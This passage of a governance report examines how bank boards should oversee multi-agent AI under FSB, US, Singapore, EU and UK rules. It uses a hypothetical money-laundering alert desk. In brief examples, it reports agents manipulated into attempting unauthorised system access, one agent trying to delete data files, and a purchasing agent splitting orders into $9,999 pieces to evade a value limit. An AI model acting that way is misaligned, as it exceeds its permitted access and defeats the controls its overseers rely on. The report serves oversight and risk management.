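The Financial Stability Board strengthened its recommendations on agents in the final report in response to feedback, firms' growing interest in the technology and its distinct risks, according to *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters article in The Express Tribune. Firms should now set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, and oversee higher-risk uses more intensively. This adds to practice 10, on human oversight. DIGIT reports further additions on documentation, transparency and third-party risks.

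The Financial Stability Board also dropped a guideline that firms should treat AI as "synthetic employees". The Express Tribune reports that firms should instead recognise that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. Managers who think of agents as employees could rely on habits that agents may not have, such as querying an odd result.

DIGIT describes a case study from the final report that shows why firms should test agents before using them. During testing, a large life insurer found that people could manipulate its agents into trying to access systems without authorisation. One agent tried to delete data files.

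The June draft already warned that agents may interact in ways nobody anticipated, even without colluding, and that people cannot realistically monitor every agent decision in real time as use grows. The four governance practices give directors good reasons to ask how a process behaves as a whole, but they leave firms to decide how to find out.

### US guidance and its missing agents

The main US guidance on the risk of relying on models does not cover AI agents. The Federal Reserve issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) on 17 April 2026 with the two other federal bank supervisors, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It replaces SR 11-7, the general guidance from 2011, and SR 21-8, a 2021 statement on models that support compliance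 with anti-money-laundering law.

SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into quantitative estimates. It excludes simple arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules without using such theory. Its third footnote also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call novel and rapidly evolving. The footnote adds that a bank's own risk management and governance should determine the right controls for any tool the guidance does not cover.

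If the hypothetical bank were American, the guidance would probably cover a statistical model that raised its alerts. It would not cover the four agents that investigate those alerts or the orchestrator, which follows fixed rules. A case would therefore leave the guidance's scope at about the point where the agents start work. In *Response to Consultation*, an individual submission to the Financial Stability Board, Ekrem N warns that institutions may mistake the scope of such a framework for a statement of what supervisors expect. A bank would be making that mistake if it read the footnote as permission to leave its agents ungoverned.

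A bank could still borrow principles from the guidance for its agents. The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies say that sound practice is to assess model risk both for each model and in aggregate. Aggregate risk includes risk from interactions and dependencies among models, reliance on common assumptions, data or methods, and anything else that could affect several models at once. Shared blind spots arise among AI agents in much the same way, although the guidance was written for conventional models.

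Other parts would also transfer well. The agencies describe "effective challenge" as critical analysis by people who know the subject, are independent enough to be objective, and have enough standing in the bank to get things changed. They also recommend comparing a model's output with what later happened. A bank should generally validate a model before first using it. If an urgent need makes that impossible, the bank should tell the people concerned about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. A bank that buys a model should validate it even if the supplier withholds the code.

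The guidance is not enforceable, and the agencies state that failure to comply will not lead to supervisory criticism. An American bank therefore wouldn't face criticism merely for lacking an inventory of its models. The agencies can still act if poor management of model risk results in a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice.

SR 26-2 is also much less specific about how the board and senior management should oversee models. Under SR 11-7, the board was to set a bank-wide approach to model risk and keep that risk within its tolerance. Senior management was to put the approach into practice and report regularly to the board on significant model risk, both from individual models and in aggregate. The governance section of SR 26-2 has no equivalent passage. It recommends clear roles and accountability, attention to conflicts of interest between the people who build models and those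 who validate them, and internal audits that judge whether the bank's practices are rigorous.

Directors of American banks still have a general duty to oversee risk. The agencies have kept the idea of aggregate risk but removed the instruction to report it to the board. A board that wants to know how its models or agents could fail together would have to ask for that report itself. The agencies also planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, which would gather views and evidence but not set expectations.

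### Singapore and Hong Kong

Singapore has taken a more direct approach. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, its central bank and financial supervisor, issued its Guidelines on AI Risk Management on 7 October 2026. The consultation draft, published in November 2025, applied to all financial institutions and covered generative AI and AI agents. It made the board and senior management responsible for overseeing AI risk, putting frameworks and policies in place, and fostering a suitable risk culture. It also asked firms to identify where they use AI, keep an inventory, and assess each use by its impact, its complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it. The draft proposed giving firms 12 months after the guidelines were issued to adjust.

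The Authority's guidelines are not law, and departing from them is not an offence, but how well a firm observes them can affect the Authority's assessment of its risk. This gives them more force than SR 26-2. In 2023 the Authority convened Project MindForge, a group of financial institutions, technology companies and others. The Financial Stability Board reports that the group published a toolkit in March 2026 to help firms manage AI risk.

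The Hong Kong Monetary Authority told banks in an August 2024 circular on consumer protection that their boards and senior management remain accountable for decisions and processes driven by generative AI. It also runs a sandbox where firms can try generative AI under controlled conditions, with guidance from supervisors. The sandbox began with banks and has since expanded to securities, insurance, asset management and pensions.

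### Binding duties in the European Union

The European Union (EU) places a legal duty directly on the people at the top. Article 5 of its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025, gives a financial firm's management body ultimate responsibility for the risks of its information and communication technology. The management body must define, approve and oversee the arrangements for managing those risks, and is responsible for putting them into practice. Among other things, it must:

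- set clear roles and responsibilities for technology functions
- decide how much technology risk the firm will tolerate
- approve and periodically review the plans for business continuity and for internal technology audits
- allocate an adequate budget
- approve and review the policy on using outside technology suppliers.

Its members must also keep their knowledge of technology risk up to date, including through regular training. National authorities can penalise individual members for breaches, subject to the conditions in national law.

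DORA does not single out AI agents, but its general technology rules would cover the systems that an EU bank's alert desk runs on, including any model the bank reaches through an outside supplier. The management body would have to know, for example, how the desk would work through 10,000 alerts if that supplier failed for a week. Its rules deal much less with whether the agents' recommendations are right, so a bank could have resilient systems and still close alerts that it should report.

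The EU's AI Act regulates particular uses of AI and places its main duties on the firm. Unlike DORA, it does not list duties for the management body. Its "high-risk" uses include assessing individuals' creditworthiness, and assessing risk and setting prices for their life and health insurance. A group of agents that assessed consumers for loans would therefore probably count as high-risk. The credit entry exempts systems for detecting financial fraud. The alert desk would probably not be high-risk either, because the list does not name banks' own money-laundering checks.

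A firm that uses a high-risk system is a "deployer" under the Act. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must monitor the system and keep the logs they control, generally for at least six months. They must also tell people when they use such a system to make, or help make, decisions about them. A bank that builds its own system may also have the heavier duties of a provider. The duties apply to an "AI system", so a lender with several agents would have to decide whether they form one system or several. Treating them as one would make it easier to test the decision the applicant receives.

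Under the original Act, these high-risk duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest. Lenders can find the date that applies to them in the Act as amended. The postponement does not affect DORA.

### The United Kingdom

Britain's principles for managing model risk say more about the board than SR 26-2 does. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, set them out in supervisory statement SS1/23, which took effect on 17 May 2024. They apply to banks, building societies and certain large investment firms that have permission to use internal models to calculate their regulatory capital. The five principles cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to reduce model risk.

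Under the governance principle, the board approves the framework for managing model risk and sets the firm's appetite for that risk. The firm also assigns overall responsibility for the framework to a senior manager, who is individually accountable under a separate regime. The statement sets out expectations and is not itself a rule, but the supervisor can ask a firm to explain and correct its shortcomings.

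The British definition of a model is also broader. It covers methods with qualitative inputs and outputs, whereas the American guidance, SR 26-2, refers to quantitative estimates and excludes generative AI. An agent that turns payment records into a written recommendation could therefore count as a model in Britain but fall outside the American guidance.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) gives examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026), published in October and updated on 1 December. The examples come from its supervision, its contact with firms and its testing programmes. In November the FCA also published guidance on AI agents for firms and technology companies. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that the FCA's main concern is agents that do more than give information and start to move money, arrange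 borrowing or make investments. Firms must work out which of these activities need FCA authorisation. This matters more for a bank offering an agent to its customers than for an internal desk whose agents prepare files for analysts.

### The regimes compared

| Regime | What it asks of the board and senior management | Force | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Stability Board, practices 1 to 4 | Set direction and risk appetite, define responsibilities, include AI in risk management, adapt | Voluntary | Final report 15 October 2026 |
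| US guidance, SR 26-2 | No passage on the board; recommends clear roles and assessing model risk in aggregate | Not enforceable; excludes generative and agentic AI | 17 April 2026 |
| Singapore's AI guidelines | In the 2025 draft, oversee AI risk and put frameworks and policies in place | Not law, but can affect the supervisor's view of a firm | Issued 7 October 2026; the draft proposed a 12-month transition |
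| EU, DORA Article 5 | Take ultimate responsibility for technology risk, approve policies and budgets, keep knowledge up to date | Binding | Applies since 17 January 2025 |
| EU, AI Act Article 26 | Duties fall on the firm: competent human oversight, monitoring, logs | Binding for high-risk uses | Originally 2 August 2026; Commission proposed up to 2 December 2027 |
| UK, SS1/23 | Approve the model-risk framework, set risk appetite, make a senior manager responsible | Supervisory expectation | In effect since 17 May 2024 |

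An international bank could reasonably adopt the Financial Stability Board's four practices as a common base and add local duties. It would gain little by designing its governance around SR 26-2 alone, because only its existing general controls would then cover its agents.

### Principles or prescription

The financial industry largely supports guidance that describes the result a firm should achieve and leaves the method to the firm. In its summary of a 21 July letter to the Financial Stability Board, the Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026) welcomes the draft's focus on outcomes and its recognition that firms can adapt their existing processes and governance. GFMA also calls on international standard-setters to coordinate, because firms that operate in many countries could otherwise face conflicting requirements.

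A good argument for this approach is that banks already manage risks from models, suppliers and technology failures, so a separate structure for AI could duplicate that work or divide responsibility for a single process. Detailed rules may also become outdated. For example, a 2024 rule that prescribed tests for a single chatbot would have missed most of what can go wrong when four agents pass a case from one to the next.

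The industry also has some sympathy from officials. The letter was addressed first to Michelle Bowman, who chaired the Financial Stability Board committee responsible for supervisory cooperation and is the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision. Campbell (2026), in *Bowman*, reports that in a speech two weeks before the letter, she favoured lighter regulation for low-risk uses of AI and described working with foreign regulators to emphasise innovation.

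Better Markets agrees that technology-neutral guidance based on outcomes suits a fast-moving field. But it objects that firms choosing from a voluntary menu of practices also have a commercial reason to move quickly, so the menu may only legitimise what they already do. It wants national supervisors to treat the practices as a minimum and turn them into enforceable expectations. It also wants a named senior person to answer for the outcomes of every important or high-risk use of AI. The firm could not pass that responsibility to a supplier, or avoid it on the grounds that nobody could explain a particular decision.

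The two sides' most practical disagreement may be over proportionality, the principle that controls should match the risk. The June draft allows smaller and less complex firms to apply only the practices relevant to them, and allows the same for lower-risk uses. Better Markets argues that the risk of the use should set the minimum, whatever the firm's size. A small bank might have only 300 money-laundering alerts a month, but if its agents missed the same kind of linked account as the hypothetical bank's agents did, criminals could use that account just as easily. For a process like this, Better Markets has the stronger argument, though a small bank could reasonably meet the same standard with fewer committees and simpler records.

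Better Markets offers no systematic evidence for its claim that firms follow voluntary frameworks only as far as they were already willing to. The final report also partly matches Better Markets' position by calling for clear approval triggers and closer oversight of higher-risk uses. Better Markets had asked for a review of the practices at least every 18 to 24 months. According to DIGIT, the Financial Stability Board has said it will update them as the technology evolves.

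Better Markets also identifies a risk that no single board can manage, even if its duties are binding. If many banks use similar models trained on similar data, they may all sell the same assets at once or miss the same fraud. Each bank can look for blind spots that its own agents share, but only supervisors can see how many banks have the same ones.

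## What directors and senior managers need to understand

Supervisors want directors to know enough about AI to question the managers who run it, but are less specific about what directors should know. In the European Union, directors have a legal duty to keep their knowledge of technology risk up to date. Australia's supervisor of banks, insurers and pension funds, APRA (2026), examined AI at a group of large firms in late 2025 and wrote to the whole industry the following April. It expects boards to understand AI well enough to set strategy and challenge managers, but found that many were still developing the technical literacy to do so. It also found that boards relied too heavily on suppliers' presentations and didn't look hard enough at how unpredictably a model might behave or how that could affect critical operations. Corrs, an Australian law firm, reports that APRA and the country's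 conduct regulator combined their expectations in a joint paper in August 2026.

A supplier's presentation usually covers the supplier's own product. A director who had attended one for each of the four agents at the hypothetical alert desk might know a lot about each agent and still not know what happens to an alert.

### Questions about a model and questions about a process

Most of the usual questions about a model have a matching question about the process, but answering one rarely answers the other. In the table, "drift" means a gradual loss of accuracy as customers, criminals or data change.

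| Topic | About one model | About the whole process |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What should the model produce? | Which decisions does the process make or shape? |
| Data | What did it learn from, and what does it receive now? | What reaches each stage, and what gets left behind? |
| Method | Roughly how does it turn data into an answer? | What route does a case take, including a case that someone sends back? |
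| Accuracy | How often is its answer right? | How often is the firm's final decision right? |
| Limits | On which cases is it unreliable? | Which agents share a model, data or instructions, and so may fail on the same cases? |
| Drift | Has its accuracy changed? | Has a change to one agent altered the final results? |
| People | Who uses its output? | Where does a person decide, and what does that person see? |
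| Consequences | What does a wrong answer cost? | Which actions can the firm not undo? |
| Suppliers | Who supplies it? | How many stages would stop if one supplier failed? |
| Control | Who can withdraw it? | Who can stop the whole process, and what happens to unfinished cases? |

A bank with a model-review team can usually answer the questions in the middle column from its files. Those in the right-hand column are harder because the answers are spread across several departments. APRA found that firms' assurance over AI was often fragmented because the risks span cyber security, data, model risk, privacy, purchasing and other specialist areas.

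The question about actions the firm cannot undo deserves particular attention when agents can act on their own. The Financial Stability Board warned in its June draft that an agent's unauthorised actions may be difficult or impossible to reverse. At the alert desk, only analysts close or report alerts, which limits the danger but doesn't remove it. The bank can correct a mistaken report, but it cannot undo the disclosure to the authorities. It can also reopen an alert closed by mistake, but the money may have gone by then.

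### Who needs to know what

Every director should be able to explain, in a couple of minutes and without notes, what the alert desk's agents prepare, what its analysts decide, and who gets hurt when a decision is wrong. A mistaken closure can let a criminal keep moving money, and a mistaken report can expose an innocent customer to investigation. Directors should also know the design's main weakness, which is that analysts judge each case from a file that agents have selected and written. They need to know who can stop the desk and which actions the bank cannot undo.

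The risk committee, a smaller group of directors who examine risk in more detail, needs to see the risks that processes share. If the model behind the alert desk also reads loan applications and sorts complaints, one fault could affect all three, and a report on the alert desk alone would not show this. APRA found that some firms depended heavily on a single provider for several uses of AI and that few had tested how they would replace a critical provider. The committee should also know where its figures come from, such as whether the checking agent's success rate is based on errors that testers planted or errors that the other agents made.

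The executive who owns the process needs much more detail, including the substance of each agent's instructions, the tools each agent can use, the reasons analysts send cases back, and any recent changes. The instruction to search by customer number, which hid the building firm director's personal account, would look too small for a board paper, but the executive should know about it. APRA saw little evidence that supplier contracts dealt specifically with model changes, audit rights or incident reporting, so an executive may have to find out whether the supplier must warn the bank before it changes a model that the desk relies on.

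Directors and senior managers do not need to know how engineers train a model, how to write the code that connects two agents, or what temperature setting an agent uses, but the firm needs staff who do. DIGIT lists understanding how AI systems produce their outcomes among the final sound practices, and APRA expects risk and internal audit teams to have the skills and tools to assess agents independently. Many of these teams lacked those skills and tools. A director can leave the technical assessment to them, but should know whether they are capable of it.

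### Drawing a one-page map

A map of the process puts the answers in one place. To draw one, the executive's staff can start with the decisions that leave the process and work backwards to the alert, listing each agent or person that handles the case. For each stage, they write down what it receives, what it decides, which model it uses, and what information may not reach the next stage. They then add the monthly volumes, the route for cases that come back, the actions the bank cannot undo, and the person who can stop the work.

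The map should leave out the steps within each stage. An agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal, according to the Financial Stability Board, and may choose different ones for the next case.

Much of the material for the map should already exist. Singapore's MindForge group has published a handbook for executives. According to a summary by the law firm Linklaters, it calls for an inventory of core information about each use of AI. The Financial Stability Board's draft suggests recording models, suppliers and dependencies. Its list does not mention what a human reviewer sees or what gets lost between agents, so staff would have to follow some real cases to find out.

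The hypothetical bank's map might look like this:

| Stage | What it sees | What it decides | Model and supplier | What may drop out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | The alert | Which case to open | No model; the bank's own program | Nothing |
| Records agent | Records under one customer number | Which records to collect | Model A, from Supplier 1 | Accounts under other customer numbers |
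| Analysis agent | The bundle of records | Which patterns look suspicious | Model A, from Supplier 1 | Past alerts and documents that it does not turn into findings |
| Drafting agent | The list of findings | What to recommend | Model A, from Supplier 1 | Findings that it omits from the summary |
| Checking agent | The draft case file | Whether the file is complete | Software from Supplier 2, which runs on Model A | Nothing, but it cannot restore what is missing |
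| Analyst | The checked case file | Whether to close, send back or report | None | The reasons for the decision, if the analyst does not record them |

Notes beneath the table would give the monthly volumes and show that the analysts send 800 alerts back to the records agent. They would also show that the head of the desk can stop the orchestrator from opening new cases.

The page shows two weaknesses that four separate approvals could easily miss. First, the bank bought its checking agent from a different supplier, perhaps to get an independent check, but that supplier's software runs on the same model as everything else. APRA observed that firms can find it hard to see the underlying model when suppliers embed AI in other software, and it expects firms to map the whole supply chain, including their suppliers' suppliers. The second weakness is in the return route, where the records agent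 may simply search under the same customer number again when an analyst asks for more information.

### Tracing a case from alert to outcome

The map is more useful when someone follows a real case across it, as the hypothetical café with the run of cash deposits and the payments abroad illustrates. The orchestrator opens a case under the café's customer number. The records agent's bundle includes an old alert that an analyst closed. The analysis agent reports the rise in cash and the new foreign account but does not include the old alert in its findings, so the drafting agent never receives it and recommends reporting the café. The checking agent finds the file complete, and the analyst reads two pages, agrees and sends the report.

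That decision may well be right, but the analyst never saw that the bank had looked at this café before, or why a colleague had closed the earlier alert. Perhaps the owner had explained that the café runs a stall at summer festivals, where most customers pay cash. That would account for the deposits but not the payments abroad, and the analyst should have had the chance to weigh it. Someone reading only the final file would have no reason to ask about the earlier alert.

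Tracing can also test whether directors and managers understand the process. *Bank boards need to reckon — right now — with the risks of AI*, an opinion article by Galletti and Goldman, two crisis-management specialists at MIT, similarly suggests that directors test how the bank would explain an AI-driven loan refusal or account freeze before it becomes front-page news. A tracing test goes a little further because it also covers how the decision came about.

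Internal audit could pick a recent case, give the director the map and the case record, and ask a few questions. Answers about the café might include these:

| Question | Inadequate answer | Adequate answer |
|---|---|---|
| What did the analyst know? | "An experienced person reviews every case." | "The two-page file. The old alert never reached it." |
| Would the checking agent have noticed a missing account? | "Yes, it caught 80% of errors in testing." | "Probably not. It reads the draft and can't search the records. The testers planted their errors in drafts." |
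| What happens if Model A fails? | "We use two suppliers." | "All four agents stop, because both suppliers rely on it." |
| What can the bank not undo? | "Nothing happens without human approval." | "It can't take back the report. If we'd closed the alert, the money might have gone before we reopened it." |

Most of the inadequate answers are true, and a director could have learned them from a good presentation, but they don't answer the question about this case. A director who admits to not knowing whether the checking agent can search the records, and says who would know, gives a better answer than one who confidently quotes the 80%. The executive who owns the process should be able to answer all four questions without help.

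Somebody other than that executive should choose the case and the questions. For *Inexpert Supervision*, Lowry, Vance and Vance (2026) interviewed 20 company directors and 18 cyber security specialists about how boards oversee cyber security. In one company, the security chief gave the board a list of questions to ask the security chief. A consultant told the researchers that anyone can download a good first question, and that expertise shows in the second, third and fourth. Auditors could therefore change the case each time and follow up on the answers, since directors may otherwise memorise the table above.

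### What directors know about AI

American boards name AI as a risk far more often than they appoint people who know about it. In 2026, 83% of S&P 500 boards had formally named AI a material risk, while 2.7% of their directors disclosed any expertise in it, according to figures from the Conference Board, a business research group, reported in Business Chief (2026).

Other counts vary widely, mainly because they measure different things. Currier, a blogger, repeats a finding that 13% of S&P 500 boards include somebody with AI-related expertise. Woerner, in *Digitally Savvy Boards*, reports that 26% of 2,788 large American companies had three or more directors who were "digitally and AI savvy". She and her colleagues at an MIT research centre searched 28,779 directors' biographies for 162 words linked to newer technologies. A mention of AI in a biography doesn't show how well the director understands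 it, since the director may only have chaired a company that sold it.

According to TABInsights, people with technology backgrounds hold more than a fifth of the board seats at 40% of North American banks, 26% of European banks and 5% of Middle Eastern banks. A technology background may have little to do with AI, and could be a career in payment networks or telephone systems.

Surveys also suggest a gap. Currier repeats a McKinsey finding that 66% of directors say their boards have limited or no knowledge or experience of AI, and that almost a third say AI isn't on the agenda. In a worldwide survey of 351 chief executives and 274 board members by the consultancy BCG, 61% of the chief executives thought their boards were rushing the adoption of AI. That figure is weak evidence that directors don't understand AI, because chief executives may have other reasons to dislike pressure from a board.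 APRA's findings deserve more weight because a supervisor examined the firms, although it looked only at large Australian ones and did not publish a count. Directors' biographies and self-ratings don't show whether they could follow a case through four agents.

### Whether training and expert directors change decisions

Some large financial groups send directors and senior managers to master classes developed with help from universities and consultants. The Financial Stability Board says these classes build the mindset needed to redesign the business around AI. That aim differs from learning to challenge a manager's account of how the alert desk works, and the case study gives no evidence that the classes changed a decision. Formal training plans may also be rare. Currier cites a finding by the National Association of Corporate Directors, an American membership body, that only 17% of boards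 had one for AI.

Several of the experts Lowry and colleagues interviewed doubted that short courses could prepare a director to oversee cyber security. One director without a security background met the company's technology and security chiefs every two months to study security in depth. The technology chief regarded the meetings as three to four hours of training for the director, and they brought no immediate benefit to the security programme. The interviews could not show whether the training helped later.

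Directors also often learned about security from the executive they were supposed to oversee. Security chiefs taught boards the basic concepts, told them what a good programme looked like and helped to decide what they would see. Lowry and colleagues call this "circular governance". They also asked 33 other security chiefs what share of their peers filter reports to the board to make themselves or their bosses look better, and the median answer was 40%. These answers are impressions of other people's behaviour and cannot establish how common filtering is, but they are a good reason for a board not to learn about an AI process only from its owner.

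Expert directors seem to make more difference. In one company, a director who was a serving technology chief urged the board to commission an independent security review. When the other directors asked what the worry was, the director replied that it was impossible to know without looking. The company's security chief told the researchers that the review would not have happened without this director, and that it had forced the team to measure its weaknesses and plan improvements.

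The wider pattern is based on opinion. All five expert directors, and 12 of 13 executives and consultants, thought that expertise substantially affected the quality of a board's questions. Only 3 of 13 directors without expertise agreed. Directors without expertise may not see what they are missing, or experts may overrate their own importance. The study was about cyber security, and it did not measure whether companies with expert directors had fewer breaches. Its findings may also apply to AI agents, since both fields are technical, change quickly and are unfamiliar to most directors, but the study did not test this directly.

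Woerner's study covers financial results, but it is weaker evidence that savvy directors caused them. Companies with three or more such directors had a return on equity, which is profit as a share of shareholders' capital, 10.9 percentage points above their industry's average. The other companies were 3.8 points below it. But the companies with savvy boards were much larger by market value, and successful companies may find it easier to recruit such directors. When the researchers reused their 2019 list of keywords, 72% of boards qualified and the link with performance disappeared. The link returned once they added newer technologies to the list. High returns would also be a poor test of oversight at the alert desk, because a bank could miss money laundering for years without any effect on its profits.

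Boards have had financial experts for much longer, which makes finance a closer comparison in one respect. Purdue University describes research linking the financial expertise of banks' audit committees to how the banks set money aside for bad loans. It recommends looking beyond basic financial literacy to deep experience in fields such as banking and accounting. This supports the view that specialised knowledge can affect a board's work, but AI agents lack the settled standards that accounting has.

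### Technologists, generalists or advisers

Those who want technologists on boards argue that only an expert can tell whether a fluent answer is also a good one. ABA Banking Journal's *Directors Briefing* (2024) called appointing a director with cyber security expertise a "high-return, low-effort action". One expert director told Lowry and colleagues that most boards could only judge their executives' credibility. Woerner's earlier research suggests that a single appointment may not be enough, because companies with one or two digitally savvy directors did no better than those with none. A board chair recalled that two such directors had mostly talked to each other, but with three the subject came up in every discussion.

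Many of the directors without expertise disagreed. They told Lowry and colleagues that a specialist might contribute little to the rest of the board's work, that other directors might rely on the specialist too much, and that someone who was an expert five years ago might not be one today. The last point is stronger for AI agents, because the field has changed so much since 2021. On this view, the whole board should have general literacy and the company should employ the experts. Citi similarly argues that, for agents, directors must speak the "language" of AI and know enough to challenge assumptions. APRA also asks for literacy from the whole board and does not require an expert member.

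A third option is to hire independent advisers, and most of the non-expert directors said they could use consultants to fill gaps in their knowledge. Several experts replied that this can amount to outsourcing oversight, and that a board without expertise may not know which review to commission or how to judge the result. Advisers are probably most useful for a narrow job with a checkable answer, such as reviewing 50 closed alerts to see whether the agents missed any linked accounts. The board should choose the adviser itself and avoid one that also sells the bank its AI.

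For the alert desk, it matters most that every director understands the process in general terms, because every director votes on whether the bank should run it. The board also needs at least one member who can ask the follow-up questions, but that person doesn't have to be an AI engineer. Missing the building firm's hidden account was a failure of investigation, and a former head of financial crime would probably have asked about linked accounts sooner than an AI engineer would. A technologist would be more likely to ask whether the checking agent shared a model with the others. A bank that can find only one such director could hire an adviser with the expertise that director lacks.

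Another objection is that deep knowledge draws directors into management. A director who understands agents may start suggesting changes to their instructions, and would then be judging their own work if the changes failed. Expert directors interviewed by Lowry and colleagues sometimes met the security chief regularly, carried messages between the security chief and the chief executive, or argued for a bigger security budget, all of which come close to managing security themselves. Yet the same study found that expertise can also help directors hold back and ask only the questions that add something. The directors in Woerner's study advised boards to spend their time on why a company uses a technology, because discussing how it does so takes too long.

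That advice needs adjusting for a multi-agent process, because a director has to know something about how a case moves through it to ask a useful question. A director can reasonably ask for a test of whether the alert desk misses linked accounts and, if it does, insist on a fix by a certain date. The executive should then decide whether to change the records agent's search or give the checking agent access to the records.

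## Deciding what the process may do and how it is stopped

The DFSA's *Frontier and agentic AI*, a discussion paper from Dubai's financial regulator, distinguishes an agent's capability, its access and its intended authority. At the hypothetical alert desk, the records agent might be capable of emailing a customer and have access to the mail system because an engineer left it connected, even though nobody at the bank intended it to write to anyone.

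An authority limit is a rule that sets which actions an agent may take alone, which need approval, and which it may never take. The board first states in its risk appetite which uses it prohibits and how much harm it will tolerate from the others. Executives turn that statement into limits on particular actions, and engineers build software to enforce them.

### From risk appetite to authority limits

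De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues describe the result as two filters. The first removes every action that the firm's policy prohibits, whoever asks for it. The second holds back actions that go beyond the agent's current role or are too risky in the circumstances, and sends them to a person. The agent may take the remaining actions without asking.

To decide where an action belongs, executives can consider what it does, how much money it involves, whether the bank can undo it and how it affects the customer. The hypothetical bank's limits might look like this:

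| Action | Limit | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the customer's records | Alone | It changes nothing, and the bank logs each search |
| Write to the customer | With approval | A letter could reveal an investigation, which many countries forbid |
| Close an alert | With an analyst's approval | The money may leave before anyone reopens the case |
| Report a customer to the authorities | With an analyst's approval, and a second person's above $1 million | The bank cannot take the disclosure back |
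| Freeze an account | Never | A mistaken freeze could stop a customer paying rent or wages |
| Change a source record or its own permissions | Never | It could destroy evidence or remove the other limits |

Limits work best when software can check them. If an agent must seek approval for "high-risk cases", it has to judge which cases are high-risk. A rule that covers payments above $50,000, or any customer who holds public office, leaves much less to interpretation. The Financial Stability Board's final report calls for clear, risk-based triggers of this kind. For agents that handle money, its June draft suggested human approval or dual authorisation above a certain value, restrictions on direct access to payment systems, and an audit trail of every transaction.

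An agent can easily get around a value limit on single transactions, as the retail purchasing agent did by splitting its orders into $9,999 pieces. Executives should therefore also limit the total for each customer over a week or a month, counting the actions of all the agents together. They also need to look for combinations of permissions that could allow customer data to leak. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues suggest a matrix of permitted actions by agent, workflow, tool, type of data and country, along with a map of how the agents depend on one another.

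### Five levels of autonomy

The same paper sorts agents into five levels of autonomy, which a board can use to quickly discuss how much freedom a process has. The right-hand column gives examples of the levels at the hypothetical desk.

| Level | How the agent works | At the alert desk |
|---|---|---|
| L0, supervised | A person reviews every output before anything happens | Analysts check the records, the findings and the draft separately |
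| L1, assisted | The agent proposes an action with its full reasoning, and a person approves it | Analysts approve each closure and report |
| L2, monitored | The agent acts alone within tight boundaries, under real-time monitoring, and escalates automatically when it reaches one | Agents close a narrow class of alerts |
| L3, delegated | The agent acts alone within broad boundaries, and people audit it periodically | Agents close most alerts |
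| L4, autonomous | People audit afterwards and review exceptions | Agents also report customers to the authorities |

The desk is closest to L1 but falls short of it because its analysts see a short case file rather than the agent's full reasoning. The bank whose agent proposes card fraud rules also works at about this level. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* describes that bank's oversight model as the most hands-on of six.

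The biggest change comes between L1 and L2, when a person stops approving each decision and is instead "on the loop", watching the process and intervening only when needed.

De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues call the levels a simplification for executives. Engineers and risk managers would work from a fuller profile that includes the scope of the agent's decisions, the sums at stake, how reversible its actions are, how quickly a person could intervene, and how sensitive its data and tools are. The researchers also warn against combining these ratings into one score, because a low rating for data sensitivity should not cancel out the risk of access to payments.

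Under the proposal, no agent moves up a level automatically, however good its record. A person has to approve the move in writing, and the firm needs evidence from stress or adversarial tests, a way to reverse the change, and a date on which the new authority expires unless someone renews it. Where the stakes are material, an independent team validates the agent first. Moving down is much easier, and a violation or a worrying trend across the agents can trigger it at once.

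There are good reasons for making upgrades harder than downgrades. A year of good results at L1 is much weaker evidence about the agents alone than about the agents and analysts working together, because the analysts corrected mistakes before they did any harm. A supplier may also have changed the model since the bank collected most of those results. Finally, a manager with a growing backlog could extend the agents' authority by one type of alert each month, in steps that each looked reasonable, until the desk had reached L3 without anyone deciding that it should.

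Keeping an agent at too low a level wastes analysts' time, but the bank can recover from that more easily than from a year of missed reports. The scheme is a proposal that its creators have tried only in simulations, so a bank adopting it would have to find out for itself how much delay the approvals cause.

### Keeping track of agents

A bank can enforce limits only on agents it knows it has. The Financial Stability Board warns of "shadow AI", meaning AI that employees use without authorisation or for unapproved purposes. Some large international banks keep a central inventory in dedicated software that tracks approvals, open problems and links between models, while some banks with fewer uses of AI keep theirs in spreadsheets. Banks have added to their inventories each agent's identifier, components and guardrails, and the tools it can access.

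De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues also propose recording each agent's version, owner, purpose and underlying model. The hypothetical bank's entry for its checking agent might read: "Version 3, Supplier 2's software on Model A. May read draft case files. May not search customer records. Approved for completeness checks at the alert desk until 30 June." A reader could see from the restriction on searching customer records that the agent cannot detect a missing account.

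The inventory becomes more useful when departments reuse agents. Suppose the bank has certified the records agent for the alert desk, and the lending department wants to use it to collect documents for loan applications. The certificate would not show whether the bank may lawfully use the same records for lending, or whether the next agent in the lending process can use the records agent's output.

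A certificate should therefore name the processes it covers and lapse when someone changes the agent's model, instructions or tools. The inventory also helps in an emergency. If the records agent turns out to miss linked accounts, the bank can look up every other process that relies on that agent.

### Written instructions and enforced limits

Engineers can impose a limit in two ways. They can write it into the agent's instructions, for example by telling the records agent never to open bank employees' files. The language model then processes the rule as text, along with the rest of its input, and usually follows it. Or they can have a separate program check each request the agent sends to the database and block the prohibited ones, whatever the model has written.

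*Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance* (De la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González, 2026), from the same Santander lab, compared the two approaches on 300 artificial banking cases. Each case had a risk score, an amount, a measure of how complete the information was, and warning flags for problems such as money laundering or sanctions. An open language model, Llama 3.1 70B, had to approve each case, approve it with conditions, escalate it, defer it or decline it, and explain why.

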